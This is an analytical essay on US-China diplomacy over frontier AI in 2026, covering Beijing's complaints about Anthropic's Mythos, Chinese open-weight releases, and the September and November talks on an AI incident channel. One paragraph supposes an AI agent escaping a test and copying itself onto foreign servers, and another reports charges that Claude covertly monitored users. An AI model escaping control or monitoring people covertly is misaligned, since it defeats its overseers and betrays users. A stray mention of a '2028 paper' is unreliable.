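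But Beijing had its own security reason to limit the release of powerful models. Trivium China warned that if a Chinese company published the weights of a model like Mythos, Americans without access to the best American models could use it to attack China. They could also use it to attack other countries, which might blame Beijing for allowing the release.

At the end of August, Z.ai, which had taken part in the ministry's meetings, published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits. This was more or less what Trivium China had warned about. Either the ministry was content with the release or it had no rule to prevent it. In October, Moonshot left security-related data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A worried ministry might want such caution, but nothing public connects the decision to the government. There is no public sign that Beijing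 had adopted general limits by early December.

The Washington Examiner reported on 21 July that the US government was meanwhile considering whether to stop American firms from using Chinese open-weight models. Both governments were thus considering restrictions on the same trade, Beijing because it might give away too much and the US government because it might let in something dangerous.

### The August complaints about Mythos

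On 4 August Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials in Beijing feared someone could use models such as Mythos as offensive weapons. The officials also questioned why Anthropic was "denying China access to the systems for normal purposes", as worded in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. In July Quartz had already described the fear of an attack, but the complaint about access was new, or at least newly public.

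The two complaints are consistent if the officials were thinking about defence. A model that can find flaws in a power grid is most frightening to a country that can't run the same search first. Chinese security specialists had been making this point since the spring.

However, the complaints imply conflicting demands on the United States. Officials who see Mythos as a weapon should want limits on what American agencies do with it, which selling the model to Chinese banks would not provide, while those who see it as an ordinary product should want Anthropic to change its sales policy. If Beijing argues convincingly that Mythos is a weapon, it also makes Anthropic's refusal easier to defend.

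The officials may also have been talking about Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. By August Anthropic was selling it to ordinary customers in supported countries, so a bank in Singapore could buy it but one in Shanghai could not. This gave China a stronger grievance than it had in April, when Anthropic was turning away nearly everybody. The grievance was also more about being treated differently from other countries than about a weapon.

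The two complaints may also have come from different people. Someone responsible for protecting networks could have made one and someone responsible for trade the other, and Bloomberg's sources may have combined them.

Beijing was also preparing countermeasures. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper summarising Bloomberg's report, wrote that China had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic or any other American developer. If Washington acted first against Chinese AI companies, Beijing might impose sanctions or add American AI companies to its restricted entity list. Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. But Chinese officials had good reason to wait, because they wanted a friendly atmosphere before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

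The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* points out that sanctions on Anthropic would have little commercial effect, because the company does not operate in China. Beijing chose its targets more carefully in June, when it put export controls on two American rare-earth firms after the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a blacklist of companies linked to the Chinese military. China does not appear to have penalized Anthropic as of early December.

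The White House barely responded to the complaints. Its spokesperson, Liz Huston, said the administration was committed to widening America's lead over the rest of the world. That statement would have given Chinese officials little encouragement to ask for access again.

### Yuyuantantian's conditions for talks

On Sunday 30 August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a post called "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The post set conditions for the coming talks. Before any "substantive" discussion, the United States would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, according to the Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. The two countries would also have to jointly draw the line between competition and real security threats.

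Washington could hardly have met the first condition in three weeks, because it had no general federal law requiring AI companies to submit to safety audits. The demand resembles a complaint Chinese experts had already made at Track 2 meetings. The post also accused the United States of trying to turn safety limits it had set alone into "the default rules for the entire world".

They singled out Claude, accusing it of exceeding its proper limits on user data, covertly monitoring people, and sending out website domains without authorisation. Bloomberg's report gives no evidence for any of these charges. The charge of covert monitoring has some basis, since Claude Code had contained hidden code that could flag users in China. Anthropic also monitors its customers for misuse, but it does so openly. The report has too little detail to judge the other two charges.

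Anthropic did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, which had asked for comment outside American office hours, and no later reply to the post seems to be public. The company's explanation of the hidden code that summer comes closest to a reply, but it addresses only part of Yuyuantantian's allegations.

The social media post deserves much more weight than a newspaper column, but less than a statement by the Foreign Ministry. Bloomberg describes the account as frequently used to signal official thinking, and it has a decent record. On 1 May 2025, during the tariff war, it reported that American officials had been approaching China about talks, and the Commerce Ministry confirmed such approaches the next day. An account like this lets Beijing state a tough position without committing a minister to it, so nobody in the government has to back down in public if Washington ignores the conditions.

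The government did not insist on the conditions. Its negotiators discussed AI with the Americans three weeks later, although Washington is not known to have proved what they required. The demands may have been an opening bid, or Beijing may not have regarded the September session as substantive. Yuyuantantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a 2 October article about what the next round of talks should cover, offers some support for the second explanation. Someone on the Chinese negotiating side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to deal with specific questions in November.

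### The talks in New York and Xi's visit

Neither government wanted to slow AI development when the talks began. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Chinese Foreign Ministry officials that week rejected American AI companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". Trump also opposed a slowdown because he thought it would help China catch up. Bessent said on 16 September that he was open to discussing shared risks and expected to cover both open-weight and closed models.

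Bessent and Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on Sunday 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) covers AI much more briefly, ending with a single sentence that says the two sides also held dialogues on AI-related issues.

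On 24 September, Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong confirmed that China and the US had held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The planned dialogue was one item in a weekend of talks that also covered tariffs. The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On 26 September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), a list of the visit's results in which AI was seventh. Besides the dialogue and the incident channel, the ministry promised another exchange in November.

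*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an assessment for the Institute for Security and Technology, says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. That is a fair description even though the two governments published their understandings the next day, because they had promised to keep talking and to open a channel whose rules they had yet to write. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

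In July, Paul Triolo thought the governments might use the talks to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most capable). The published results contain no such definition. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted the same month that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on export controls or access to technology. Chen's prediction was closer, though an incident channel could prove useful if both sides answer it.

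On 26 September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi added a point that was not in the list. He said the two presidents had agreed that their countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). A Chinese reader could easily take this as criticism of American chip controls, and perhaps of Anthropic's sales policy too. Of the published Chinese statements about the visit, it is the closest to the August complaint about access, but it is far too general to count as a request.

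In its article of 2 October, Yuyuantantian proposed a more technical agenda for November. It said the governments should first agree on how to classify AI risks, including what kinds of behaviour count as a serious loss of control, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. Finally, the account proposed involving more countries, with China taking a full part. It had also spoken to Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought the state could move ahead while Washington took its time.

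These are sensible questions, and an incident channel won't work well without answers to most of them. Suppose a Chinese lab's AI agent escaped from a test and began copying itself onto servers abroad. Beijing might think it had the problem under control and say nothing, while Washington would want to know within the hour. If the governments had not agreed beforehand that an escape was a serious incident, each could accuse the other of breaking the arrangement.

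### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November, a week before leaving for China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

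The US Commerce Department had also worsened the mood on 16 November by further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Anthropic had asked for such a measure in its 2028 paper.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against the security risks of AI and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported the same day.

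Bessent reported the most definite result. On 20 November he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xi's words, as Xinhua reported them, were more general, and Bessent did not define "major".

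That word matters because of what Chinese officials had said they feared in August. If an American agency used Mythos to search Chinese networks for flaws, a human would probably have ordered the search, and no one would call it a major military operation. The understanding Bessent described would therefore do little to protect China from what its officials feared most.

In the same interview, Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Chinese officials had said much the same about Mythos three months earlier, before China had strong hacking models of its own.

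It is unclear whether the November exchange promised in September took place. Bessent had said on CNBC that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. No report of a separate session had appeared by early December. The officials may have met around the time of the presidents' meeting, or the two governments may have decided that the presidents' meeting was enough. Abiri wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent said he expected.

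### Was access to American models on the table?

Officials could have raised access to Mythos in private. Xinhua's single sentence on the New York talks is too vague to rule this out, and both governments had reasons to keep quiet about it. Congress would have been angry with any American negotiator who considered giving China access, while a Chinese request that failed would have repeated the embarrassment of May.

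The public evidence suggests access was at most a minor topic. It does not appear in the Chinese list of September results or in either president's reported remarks in Shenzhen. Its absence from Yuyuantantian's agenda is stronger evidence, because the account had talked to someone on the negotiating side and had no need to be diplomatic.

Beijing also had less reason to ask by then, because from the end of August any Chinese company with enough computing power could run GLM-5.3. Asking Washington would also have been awkward, since Bessent could have replied that the decision was Anthropic's. He couldn't say that about chips, which the government itself restricted, and that may be one reason chips kept coming up and models did not.

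Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so trade is likely to take up much of the meeting.
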